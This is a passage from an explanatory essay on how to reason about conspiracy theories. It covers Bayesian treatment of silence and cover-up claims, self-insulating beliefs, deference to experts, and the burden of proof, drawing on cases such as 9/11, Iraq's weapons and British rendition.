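Ross is right, however, that silence can't settle a case on its own. Suppose a claim starts at 10% and alleges a plot of 10,000 people that has lasted 25 years. Such a plot would have a 37% chance of still being secret at Grimes's lowest p, so the silence lowers the claim's probability to about 4%. If someone then finds a document that is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true, the probability rises to about 45%, and the claim deserves a serious investigation. Silence matters little for small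 plots. Ross calculates that a plot of 100 people would have only a 4% chance of exposure in a century at the same p, so the absence of a leak is almost no reason to doubt that three officials shared a bribe.

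## Theories that turn counter-evidence into support

In 1921 the London *Times* showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed record of a Jewish plan to rule the world, was a forgery. Whoever wrote it had copied long passages from a French satire about Napoleon III. According to Boudry, many admirers of the book replied that the exposure was a Jewish campaign against a leaked document, and so treated the evidence of forgery as a sign that the book was genuine.

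Keeley knew of no theories except conspiracy theories whose defenders treat counter-evidence as support. The more evidence the authorities produce for their own account, the more believers remark on how badly "They" must want everyone to accept it.

### Why a plot predicts some concealment

This reasoning is more sensible than it sounds. People who are hiding a crime try to avoid detection, so someone who suspects a plot has good reason to expect denials, missing files and false trails. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, are also very hard to detect, but as Keeley remarks, they don't try to avoid detection. Keeley argues that expecting concealment isn't ad hoc, the term philosophers use for a change to a theory whose only purpose is to save it from refutation.

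Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. Keeley notes that applying this rule strictly would have ended the Watergate and Iran-Contra investigations early, so a theory is not faulty just because it is hard to refute.

But expecting concealment only makes some counter-evidence worthless, not favourable. If 99% of innocent politicians and 95% of guilty ones would deny taking a bribe, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and barely changes the odds of guilt. Concealment also has limits. Fraudsters at a bank can alter the bank's records but not the statements its customers have kept, so a match between the two is real evidence against fraud.

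A defence can sometimes give people reason to be suspicious, as when a company publishes a forty-page rebuttal of an accusation nobody has made, which innocent companies rarely do. But an innocent government would certainly publish a long report on the collapse of two skyscrapers, so the length of such a report isn't suspicious.

### A recipe for any event

Boudry compares conspiracy theories to black holes, an image the philosopher Stephen Law had used for irrational beliefs in general. Once believers credit the plotters with enough skill and power, no evidence can change their minds. They can even explain a failed plot such as Watergate by saying that the plotters let it come out so that people would think plots always come out.

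Boudry gives a recipe for building a conspiracy theory about any event, to show how easy it is. The theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 follows the recipe closely.

| Step in the recipe | The controlled-demolition theory |
|---|---|
| Call the official account a cover story | Explosives, not planes and fire, destroyed the towers |
| If the official account already contains a plot, put another one behind it | Al-Qaeda was a front for people in the US government |
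| Look for loose ends in the official account | Burning jet fuel can't melt steel |
| Accuse someone who benefited | The Bush administration wanted a reason to go to war |
| Explain why nobody has found evidence of the plot | The plotters removed the traces |
| Explain the evidence against the plot | The plotters faked it |
| Explain the critics | The plotters have paid or fooled them |

Burning jet fuel does not get hot enough to melt steel, but steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point. Engineers who studied the collapse of the World Trade Center concluded that the fires weakened the damaged towers until they gave way.

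Believers can also treat facts that fit the official account as evidence against it. On 9/11, a passer-by found a hijacker's passport near the towers before they fell. Buenting and Taylor call evidence like this "fortuitous" because it supports the official account so neatly that it looks planted. Dentith replies that we can't tell planted evidence from a lucky find without some idea of how often officials plant evidence. The passport's survival is also less surprising given that paper from the planes and offices came down all over lower Manhattan. And if facts that don't fit the official account show that it is false, while facts that fit it well show that somebody planted them, then both kinds of fact count against it.

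Because people can build a conspiracy theory around any event, the existence of one tells us very little. Boudry confidently predicts that after the next terrorist attack, someone will say the government staged it. Suppose people make that accusation after 99% of the attacks that governments stage and 98% of those they don't. The accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.01. Boudry thinks this justifies replying "that's just a conspiracy theory" before looking into the matter. It does justify ignoring the bare accusation, but a ratio so close to 1 leaves the claim's probability almost unchanged rather than lowering it, so any evidence offered for the claim still needs weighing.

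The recipe also produces rival theories. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans said that Oswald had not acted alone in killing Kennedy, but they disagreed about who had helped him. The mafia and the federal government got 13% each, the CIA 7%, and Fidel Castro's Cuba 5%. Boudry says that if any of these could have planted evidence against the others, we cannot rule any of them out. In Watergate, by contrast, separate lines of evidence led to the same people. But Boudry goes too far in suggesting that the evidence supports all such rivals equally. Theories can fit the same facts without being equally probable, as in the warehouse fire.

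Boudry's rule of thumb is that a conspiracy hypothesis is unfounded once its defenders can save it only by assuming that the plotters are superhumanly clever and powerful. The rule applies well to the demolition theory, but it is less useful for a theory that requires only one corrupt police chief and a newspaper that doesn't investigate.

### Beliefs that no evidence can change

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, finds fault with the believer rather than the theory. A belief in a conspiracy is self-insulated if the believer uses the conspiracy to dismiss any counter-evidence they could come across in normal circumstances, which excludes fantastic evidence such as the word of an all-knowing oracle. Someone might believe that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. If they would start to doubt it when acupuncture failed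 to cure their own flu, their belief isn't self-insulated. Napolitano proposes using "conspiracy theory" only for self-insulated beliefs, so the same claim could be a conspiracy theory when one person believes it and not when another does.

Napolitano argues that it is always irrational to hold a belief in a conspiracy that no evidence could change. A reasonable person's belief could be that fixed in only two cases. The person could already be certain, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 100%, but nobody can reasonably be certain of a secret plot. Or every possible piece of evidence could be equally likely with and without the plot, which is possible only if the claim is too vague to predict anything.

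Napolitano illustrates this with two versions of the demolition theory. The vague version says that somebody was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth. If investigators find no explosives, a believer can say that the plotters faked the report or didn't use explosives. The specific version says that officials smuggled in nano-thermite, a material that burns hot enough to cut steel, and planted it in the beams. This version makes predictions, and the evidence went against them. Napolitano cites the lack of explosive residue and the enormous amount of thermite needed.

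Believers can respond by retreating to the vague version of the theory, which is at least as probable as the specific one. But they then lose the evidence that made the specific version attractive. They are left with little besides distrust of the official account, which also supports other alternatives to that account.

J. C. M. Duetz argues in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs* that Napolitano's definition does not meet Napolitano's own standards of fitting ordinary language and being useful to researchers. In everyday speech, the claim that NASA faked the moon landing is a conspiracy theory however stubbornly anyone believes it. It is also unclear how many people hold such beliefs the way Napolitano describes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot that argued against it using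 specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people who seem immune to evidence may not have heard any that addresses their reasons.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the towers

Scientists also protect their theories from awkward facts. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it.

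Clarke applied Lakatos's idea of progressive and degenerating research programmes to conspiracy theories. Lakatos described a programme as a core surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which are side assumptions, such as the number of planets, that scientists can change to save the core. By his standard, adding Neptune was a progressive change, and adding Vulcan turned out not to be.

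According to Noordhof, Clarke later made a different complaint about the demolition theory, arguing that its supporters hadn't developed it in enough detail to make testable predictions and kept it going by pointing to failures in the official account. They therefore had few failed predictions to explain away. Harris objects to the whole approach because Lakatos never said how long one may reasonably defend a degenerating programme. That is true, and a sensible astronomer could have believed in the planet Vulcan in 1860.

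Noordhof lists four features that count against believing a theory. Two are conflict with a well-supported official account and with most independent experts. The other two concern how people defend the theory, and one of these is "counterevidence neutralisation". Whenever the facts go against the theory, its defenders adjust it to fit them, without asking what else would be true if the adjustment were right. Noordhof thinks "insulation" is the wrong word for this, because the evidence does change the theory. For example, someone who says that a clean-up team removed the explosive residue has added a claim to the theory, but doesn't look for evidence of the team.

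The remaining feature is a lack of explanatory constraint. Psychology can't predict in detail what a particular person will do, so a theorist can nearly always think of beliefs and motives that would explain someone's behaviour. The theorist can also adjust how competent the plotters are, making them careful enough to rig two skyscrapers in secret but careless enough to plant a suspiciously clean passport. Noordhof thinks this matters less when we know the people well or have a lot of testimony about them.

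Noordhof blames only believers who are at least dimly aware that their theory has these features. A patient who believes a trusted doctor's claim that the government is covering up the dangers of a vaccine may be wrong without being at fault.

Basham defends people who see a plot behind missing evidence, arguing that a competent plot would leave none, so we can't rule one out and the reasonable response is to remain agnostic. Noordhof replies that we can think something is probably false even if we can't rule it out. People often blunder, gossip or change sides, so when evidence is missing, the better explanation is usually that there was no plot.

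### Sharing the blame

Probability theory can show how far a believer may reasonably blame counter-evidence on a side assumption rather than on the theory itself. The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out a method for this in 2001. The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman used it in 2019 to explain why people cling to strong beliefs of all kinds, and Poth and Dolega applied it to conspiracy theories in *Believing Conspiracy Theories*.

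Suppose someone is 60% sure of a plot, and an inquiry then reports that it found nothing. They think there is a 50% chance that the inquiry was honest. An honest inquiry would miss a real plot 5% of the time and would clear innocent people 95% of the time, while a dishonest one would always find nothing. Here is what to expect in 1,000 such cases:

| Situation | Cases | Cases where the inquiry finds nothing |
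|---|---|---|
| Plot, honest inquiry | 300 | 15 |
| Plot, dishonest inquiry | 300 | 300 |
| No plot, honest inquiry | 200 | 190 |
| No plot, dishonest inquiry | 200 | 200 |

The inquiry finds nothing in 705 cases. A plot existed in 315 of them, so the probability of a plot falls from 60% to 45%. The inquiry was honest in 205 of the 705, so trust in it falls from 50% to 29%. This person can reasonably trust the inquiry less, as long as they also become less confident in their theory.

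The size of the drop depends on how much they trusted the inquiry to begin with. With 90% initial trust, the probability of a plot would have fallen to 19%, and trust in the inquiry only to 79%. With 10% trust, the probability of a plot would have fallen only to 58%.

Strevens's formula covers the simpler case where an honest inquiry never makes a mistake:

new probability of the plot = P × (1 − T) ÷ (1 − P × T)

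P is the probability of the plot beforehand, and T is the probability that the inquiry is honest if there was a plot. With P at 60%, the result is 43% if T is 50% and 13% if T is 90%. The evidence counts more against whichever assumption the person was less sure of. Poth and Dolega conclude that protecting a belief in this way isn't irrational in itself. In their view, the problem lies in the biases and assumptions people start with, and in failing over time to settle on beliefs that the evidence supports.

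The table also suggests why a believer can feel vindicated by an inquiry that finds nothing. The probability that there was a plot and that the inquiry was covering it up rises from 30% before the report to 43% (300 out of 705) afterwards. This larger and more alarming story becomes more probable, even though a plot of any kind becomes less probable, because the report nearly eliminates the possibility of a plot that an honest inquiry would have found.

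A report that finds no plot could make the plot itself more probable, but only on strange assumptions, and Napolitano finds it hard to imagine such a case. Suppose that if there was a plot, the plotters would certainly control the inquiry, and that if there wasn't, the inquiry would be honest. The inquiry would then find nothing in all 600 plots and in 380 of the 400 innocent cases, so finding nothing would raise the probability of a plot from 60% to 61%. But these assumptions also imply that if an inquiry did announce a plot, there wasn't one, since real plotters would never have allowed the announcement, and hardly anyone who distrusts an inquiry would accept that.

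On the original figures, the inquiry would find a plot in 295 cases, and 285 of those would involve a real one, so a finding of a plot should raise ordinary believers' confidence to 97%. If the inquiry found no plot, their confidence should fall to 45%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these two figures average out at the 60% they started with. Anyone who would become more confident if the inquiry found a plot must therefore become less confident if it didn't.

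### What each rescue costs

A claim used to rescue a theory from counter-evidence should, like any other claim, be stated clearly, given a probability and supported by evidence of its own. For example, "The inquiry was a whitewash" could mean that the chairman took money, that the staff were incompetent or that somebody withheld documents, and each of these would leave different evidence.

Readers should estimate how reliable an inquiry is likely to be before it reports, because they may be tempted to trust it less after an unwelcome conclusion. The same estimate should apply to findings they like. A reader who thinks an official report is fraudulent can't then rely on a puzzling detail from it without explaining why the fraudsters left that detail in.

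The probability of a plot falls further as counter-evidence accumulates. If five separate inquiries find nothing, and the reader gives each an independent 50% chance of being honest, the probability falls from 60% to 6%. It would fall only to 46% for a reader who thinks that either all five are honest or the same people control all five, with a 50% chance of each. But 50% is a remarkably high chance to give to one group controlling five separate inquiries. If the reader would have put that chance at 5% before seeing the results, the probability of a plot falls to 9%.

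A claim of dishonesty also needs support from something other than the theory it protects. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* (2020) describes how believers can reason in a circle. They reject an expert report because they believe there is a conspiracy, but their only reason for believing this is the report itself, which they read as a fake. Reinterpreting the report is legitimate if they already have separate evidence of a conspiracy, but that evidence has to show that the plotters could have influenced this particular report.

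### When someone really is lying

Particularists point out that real conspirators do spread false information. According to Dentith, Soviet agents coined the Russian word for "disinformation" in the late 1930s to discredit an inquiry led by the American philosopher John Dewey. The inquiry had found that the Moscow Trials, in which Stalin's government accused old revolutionaries of plotting with Leon Trotsky, were a sham, so the conspirators were the ones complaining about fabricated evidence. Forgers can also fake the signs of official backing, and *Contrarianism, Conspiracy Theories and Epistemic Forgeries* (2025) warns that this can mislead experts as well as the public.

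Dentith adds that only some conspiracy theories depend on claims of disinformation, and that each such claim needs assessing on its own merits. Showing that nobody tampered with a document removes one excuse for ignoring its contents, but it doesn't rule out a plot.

People who are not conspiracy theorists also rescue their theories from counter-evidence. When searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, some supporters of the war said that Saddam Hussein must have moved them to Syria. This was possible, but the claim needed evidence of trucks, routes and storage sites, just as the demolition theory needs evidence of explosives.

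At the July 2026 conference where Dentith and Pigden spoke, Clarke asked whether blaming a cover-up differs in any important way from changing an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis. One difference is that a faulty telescope can err in any direction, while a cover-up distorts evidence only against the theory, so it can be used to dismiss almost any unwelcome evidence. But people carry out cover-ups, and investigators can look for signs of them.

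In 2016, for example, a hacker calling himself Guccifer 2.0 published documents stolen from the US Democratic Party and said he was a lone Romanian. Security experts suspected that Russian intelligence had invented him. A journalist tested this by writing to him in Romanian, and his replies were short and full of mistakes. Two years later, American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking and described how the officers had created him.

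## How much weight official accounts and experts carry

Few people who hear about an alleged plot can check the evidence themselves. Most don't know how steel behaves in a fire or how election officials check signatures, so they rely on people who do. Philosophers disagree about how much they should rely on others, and whether they should rely on officials as much as on experts.

### Levy's case for deferring

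Neil Levy gave the best-known argument for deferring to experts. In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), he holds that it is almost never rational, for laypeople or intellectuals, to accept a conspiracy theory rejected by the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning the people and institutions with recognised expertise on the question. He reasons that much of our knowledge depends on many people working together. An engineering report on a collapsed building relies on metallurgists, instrument makers and reviewers who look for mistakes, while someone reading about the collapse alone at home has none of that help. Levy also cites the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who found that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices until they have to explain how they work.

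Levy concludes that such a theory is "prima facie unwarranted", or unwarranted at first sight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting advice is to believe an explanation to the degree that the epistemic authorities accept it. Levy also warns that intellectuals who embrace a conspiracy theory risk losing touch with the colleagues whose criticism they would need to evaluate it.

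*When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* defends a similar conclusion for laypeople. If a theory conflicts with what a reliable source says, a layperson can reasonably reject it, even if they can't answer a believer's arguments. Non-experts can be reliable sources too. The parents, teachers and police officers who were at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 are good witnesses against the theory that somebody staged the shooting there. A source can also count against a theory without mentioning it. A history book that describes the Holocaust gives its readers reason to reject the claim that the Holocaust was a hoax.

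One objection is that a perfect cover-up would produce exactly the same testimony. The paper replies that people know the money in their wallets isn't counterfeit, although a good counterfeit would fool them. That is a fair reply, but people are justified in trusting their banknotes because forgeries are rare, since looking at a note gives almost no evidence against a perfect forgery. Likewise, if a plot could control every report, the reports would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and only a low prior could justify rejecting the theory.

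Thorpe and Kallestrup's "genuine generalism" defines conspiracy theories as theories that the testimony of better-placed people undermines. Suppose a man decides from photographs that saboteurs brought down a bridge, but the engineers who examined the wreckage report that a bolt failed. The photographs no longer justify his belief. On this definition, people who have heard such testimony and have no good reason to doubt it shouldn't believe a conspiracy theory. The accepted account of Watergate doesn't count as one.

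The definition is coherent, but a person judging a new accusation still has to find out whether the people who contradict it are in a better position to know. Even that isn't enough, because plotters know more about their plot than anyone else. In the summer of 1973, Nixon knew better than any reporter whether he had joined the Watergate cover-up, but his denial should not have settled the question.

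### Officials and experts

A theory becomes official when an influential institution endorses it. Dentith (2018) argues in *Expertise and conspiracy theories* that the endorsement may be political, so it can't show by itself that the evidence supports the theory. Dentith quotes David Coady's remark that the official version of an event is often "just as conspiratorial as its rivals". Levy accepts that official and epistemic authority are different, but disagrees with Dentith about how easily an ordinary person can tell them apart.

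Officials and experts sometimes disagree. Harris points out that Donald Trump, while president, repeatedly said that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, although election security specialists rejected the claim. Anyone who deferred to the president over the specialists would have believed a conspiracy theory. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* criticizes generalists for tending to overlook theories that dominant institutions spread.

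Harris grants that credentials go with reliability only where the system that awards them works well. That system failed in Stalin's Soviet Union, where Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and, for years, biologists who defended genetics risked their jobs or worse. A citizen who followed the credentialed consensus would have formed false beliefs about heredity. *Contrarianism, Conspiracy Theories and Epistemic Forgeries* makes the general point that opposing an official account is irrational only if that account has the promised rigour.

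Authorities can also be insincere. Dentith thinks this is a bigger problem in politics than in science, because a scientist who lies about results typically loses their career, while a politician may have respectable reasons to deceive, such as protecting secret negotiations. Coady (2007) argues that even if a society's officials deserved almost complete trust, the public's complacency would tempt them to exploit it, so they wouldn't deserve that trust for long. Coady therefore worries less about conspiracy theorists than about people who are too unwilling to believe in conspiracies.

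This is a strong argument that somebody must keep checking officials, but it doesn't follow that everybody should distrust them. Most customers never audit their bank, but they can reasonably trust it as long as competent people audit it. If those people lost their jobs or their access to the books, the customers' trust would become less reasonable, even if the bank remained honest.

### Claims that cross several fields

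The theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center makes claims about physics and about the intentions of American officials. Dentith concludes that no single group is expert on the theory as a whole, and that expertise in it has to be "improvised" from several fields. Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, distinguishes three levels of expert. A virologist may know whether a virus came from a laboratory but not whether officials covered it up. A historian or journalist may know one alleged plot thoroughly but be unable to judge others. An expert on conspiracy theories in general could tell the good ones from the bad, but Tsapos thinks nobody has yet identified such people.

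Tsapos also distinguishes having a reputation for expertise from actually knowing more than others. Drawing on computer simulations of how beliefs spread, Tsapos concludes that rejecting people who really know more is a worry if we want accurate beliefs, but that we can't say how urgent the worry is without knowing who those people are.

Splitting the claim into parts reduces the difficulty, because every essential part has to be true and most parts belong to a recognisable field. In the tap water example, the full accusation had a probability of about 6%, and the plant had a 50% chance of being the source. If a hydrologist's tests cut that 50% to 5%, the probability of the full accusation falls to 0.6%, and we can set it aside without an expert on corrupt regulators. If the tests prove that the plant was the source, the probability of the full accusation rises only to 12.5%. Experts in one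 field can therefore refute a theory that spans several, but they can't establish it.

Dentith proposes a "community of inquiry" in which accredited experts, police officers, judges, journalists and ordinary citizens investigate together. Because its members have no common employer, they would be harder to corrupt, and some would probably expose any who were insincere. Dentith admits that existing groups of this kind, such as those arguing over Kennedy's assassination, have split into hostile camps. A mixed group also needs the power to demand documents, which citizens rarely have.

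### Iraq's weapons

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. The next month the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. According to Dentith, both governments used the label "conspiracy theorists" for people who doubted that Iraq was still developing such weapons. After the March 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles, and several official inquiries investigated the mistake.

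The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that US intelligence agencies had overstated most of the main judgements in their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, or lacked the intelligence to support them. In 2005 the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything concerning Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their belief that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story. German intelligence had not let American officers question him.

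In Britain, a 2004 review led by the former civil servant Robin Butler found that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining that intelligence staff thought it referred to short-range battlefield weapons. In 2016, John Chilcot's inquiry found that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

Some experts had been right about Iraq. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, who knew most about enriching uranium, said the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably for rockets, but the joint estimate sided with the CIA, which thought they were for a nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active weapons programmes. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from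 Niger were forgeries. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office about eleven years before its date.

The case gives more reason to distrust governments than experts, but it also weakens Levy's rule. Most intelligence analysts were experts too, and even the French and German governments, which opposed the war, suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons. A newspaper reader who asked what "the experts" thought would have got the wrong answer, and would have done better to ask which experts had been inside the buildings.

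The case also shows that an official account can be false without a plot behind it. The Senate committee and the Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. These reassurances deserve some caution, because President Bush appointed the commission, which had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, and Tony Blair's government appointed Butler. Their criticisms are more convincing, since a friendly inquiry has little reason to criticise its patron without cause. In 2008 the Senate committee, by then under Democratic control, added that the intelligence had not supported the administration's suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Together, the inquiries support the conclusion that officials believed in the weapons and exaggerated how sure they were,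 but not the claim that officials knew there were none.

### How far distrust has to spread

Keeley thinks believers in a mature conspiracy theory end up distrusting more and more institutions. They start with the investigators who found nothing, then come to distrust the journalists who accepted the investigators' report and the legislators who failed to question it. Keeley takes this as a reason to give up the theory, though someone could also conclude that the institutions don't deserve trust.

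Clarke replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that believers can usually confine their distrust to particular people and issues. Even Watergate required distrust only of certain people in the government. The philosopher Juha Räikkä agrees that most conspiracy theories don't require general distrust, but adds that one that did would be less credible for that reason. He contrasts Watergate with the theory that the Earth is flat, which involves institutions from many parts of society.

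Clarke and Räikkä seem right that distrust can stay local. In Watergate, for example, the case against Nixon relied on the FBI, the courts, Congress and the press, so believing it meant trusting some institutions over others. A flat-Earther has to distrust surveyors, airlines and the space agencies of rival countries, which leaves hardly anyone to rely on. Keeley's argument therefore works best against theories that need many unconnected institutions to lie.

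The reason for distrust also matters. Someone may think a health agency lied about one drug because its director owned shares in the manufacturer. That person can still trust the agency's measles figures, since the motive doesn't apply to them. A person who thinks the agency lied because agencies always lie has no similar reason to trust those figures.

Basham objects that judging whether a society contains a major conspiracy is circular, because it requires knowing how far to trust the society's institutions, and that depends on how conspiratorial the society is. He recommends agnosticism about most conspiracy theories, except those that contradict themselves. But we can assess a society's openness bit by bit, by looking at whether its courts convict powerful people, whether its newspapers embarrass their owners' friends, and whether official inquiries ever find against the government. Such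 events don't prove that a society is open, but they are more likely in an open one.

### Tests for a source

Likelihood ratios also show how much weight to give a source's word. Suppose 1,000 companies are accused of fraud and 100 are guilty. As with the politicians accused of bribery, 95% of the guilty and 99% of the innocent would deny it. An independent audit would clear 10% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent.

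| Result | Guilty companies | Innocent companies | Chance that a company with this result is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company denies the fraud | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| The company doesn't deny it | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| The audit clears the company | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| The audit doesn't clear it | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A denial lowers the chance of guilt only from 10% to 9.6%. The audit's finding had a 10% chance of occurring if the company was guilty and a 95% chance if it was innocent. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.105, which cuts the odds of guilt roughly tenfold. A missing denial is more informative than a denial because it is rare, although some innocent companies keep quiet on their lawyers' advice.

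The audit's value depends on the auditor's independence from the accused company. Suppose that 30 of the 100 guilty companies have an auditor who will clear them whatever the books show. Those 30 pass, along with 7 of the other 70, so auditors clear 37 guilty companies instead of 10. The chance that a cleared company is guilty rises from 1.2% to about 4%, and the audit now cuts the odds of guilt by a factor of less than three. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so Andersen had a strong reason to keep the client. Critics can have interests too, as in Räikkä's example of a fossil-fuel industry employee who says that global warming is a plot.

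A source also needs access to the facts. Sources with access often lack independence, since the people who know most about a company tend to work for it. An outsider with the legal power to demand documents has both, and so, in a way, does an insider who speaks against their own interest. John Dean's testimony about Watergate deserved more weight than Nixon's denial partly because Dean was admitting to his own crimes.

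Another guide is what a source stands to lose by being wrong. A witness under oath risks prison for lying, while an anonymous commentator risks nothing. But a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught. Andersen lost its business over Enron, and the risk of that hadn't stopped it from approving the company's accounts.

Finally, other people should be able to check what the source says. Dentith mentions David Irving, whom many readers regarded as an expert on the Second World War. In the 1990s Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. Her lawyers hired another historian, Richard Evans, who traced Irving's footnotes back to the original documents and found that he had repeatedly misrepresented them. The judge agreed in 2000. Irving had kept his reputation for decades, but Evans was able to expose him because the footnotes showed which documents to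 check. A source who cites only confidential contacts may be honest, but other people can't check the claims in this way.

### The label as a deflection

Officials sometimes answer an accusation by calling it a conspiracy theory. In December 2005 Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, gave evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee about rendition, the American practice of secretly flying terrorism suspects to countries where they might face torture. He said there was no truth in claims of British involvement, "unless we all start to believe in conspiracy theories" and think that officials and ministers are lying. The committee was not satisfied, and its *First Report*, published in 2006, concluded that the government had a duty to look into the allegations.

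The allegations were substantially true. In 2008 the British government admitted that two American flights carrying detainees had refuelled on the British island of Diego Garcia. In 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, documents found in Tripoli showed that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had helped deliver the Libyan dissident Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, to Gaddafi's government in 2004. The government apologised to them in May 2018. A month later Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported 28 cases in which British agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations, and three in which they had paid or offered to pay towards one. The committee had ended its inquiry early because the government wouldn't let it question the officers involved, so the true numbers may be higher.

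This doesn't prove that Straw was lying. In *Statement on the Intelligence and Security Committee Reports on Detainee Mistreatment* (2018), which his solicitors, Kingsley Napley, released that day, Straw said that he had been formally responsible for MI6 but had only now learned much of what the agencies had done. He also said that the committee had never invited him to give evidence. But his answer in 2005 was poor evidence even if he meant it. His department was among the accused. He also argued that the claim could be true only if many officials were lying, when it needed only a few intelligence officers to have kept quiet, as their job requires.

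In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, Pigden gives a similar example from the previous month. The *Daily Mirror* had reported a leaked memo in which President Bush proposed bombing the headquarters of the broadcaster al-Jazeera in Qatar. Blair replied that legal proceedings limited what he could say, "but honestly, I mean, conspiracy theories…". Pigden notes that Blair dismissed the report without denying it, and treats the memo as proof that the report was true. That case is less certain, because the government never published the memo and an official told the newspaper that Bush had been joking.

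A minister who wants to rebut a false accusation can usually respond in a way that would be risky if the accusation were true, such as naming the records that would disprove it and letting an outsider inspect them. Guilty and innocent officials can call an accusation a conspiracy theory equally easily, so doing that should barely change the odds that the accusation is true.

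## Who has to prove what

An official who calls an accusation a conspiracy theory often adds that the accuser has no proof, and the accuser often answers that the official hasn't disproved it. Each is saying that the other has the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence for a claim or else lose the argument by default. People try hard to put this burden on their opponents because whoever escapes it can win without offering any evidence.

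### Plausibility and cost

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish evidential burdens of proof from prudential ones. An evidential burden depends only on how plausible a claim is to begin with, so an improbable claim needs strong evidence. A prudential burden also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A smoke alarm should go off on weak evidence, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed fire can kill people. Criminal courts require strong evidence, because most people think it is worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

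A claim's plausibility matters even when ignoring the claim could do great harm. If mobile phones caused cancer, ignoring the danger would be disastrous, but Pigliucci and Boudry point out that we also have to ask how likely such weak radiation is to cause cancer. Someone who considered only the size of the possible harm would have to ban almost everything.

They want priors to come from agreement among the relevant experts. Otherwise a believer in alien visits could say that thousands of reported sightings had raised their own prior so high that any strange light was probably a spacecraft. Expert agreement works less well for secret plots, because some of the experts may work for the accused. Measured rates of misconduct are a better starting point where they exist.

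A popular rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject it, partly because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. "The minister took a bribe" means the same as "the minister did not refuse every bribe". They also point to Holocaust denial. Historians make the positive claim that the Nazis murdered people with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, and deniers say that they didn't. But the historians met their burden long ago, so it now rests on the deniers.

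Pigliucci and Boudry also borrow a distinction between global and local burdens of proof from Henry Prakken and other researchers on legal argument. The global burden applies to the main claim a person wants to establish and stays the same throughout a discussion. Local burdens apply to single steps in the argument and can pass back and forth. A campaigner who accuses a chemical plant of poisoning a town's water has the global burden. If the plant's managers reply that the campaigner's laboratory faked its results, they take on a local burden to prove the fakery.

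### Whether both sides owe reasons

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) argues that one side should rarely win by default. Räikkä had written that an intelligent arguer tries to avoid the burden of proof and be presumed right until someone proves otherwise. Dare and Kingsbury reply that this makes sense mainly where people care more about something other than the truth. In a formal debate, a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the judges are comparing performances. A criminal court frees a defendant if the prosecution doesn't prove its case, but nobody has to believe that the defendant is innocent. In one of their examples, a New Zealand judge dismissed a cannabis charge because the police search had been unreasonable, although officers had found the drug in the man's pocket.

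Libel law shows how much depends on who has the burden of proof. When David Irving sued Deborah Lipstadt in England, she had to prove that what she had written about him was true. Given the same evidence about his footnotes, an American court would have required him to prove that it was false.

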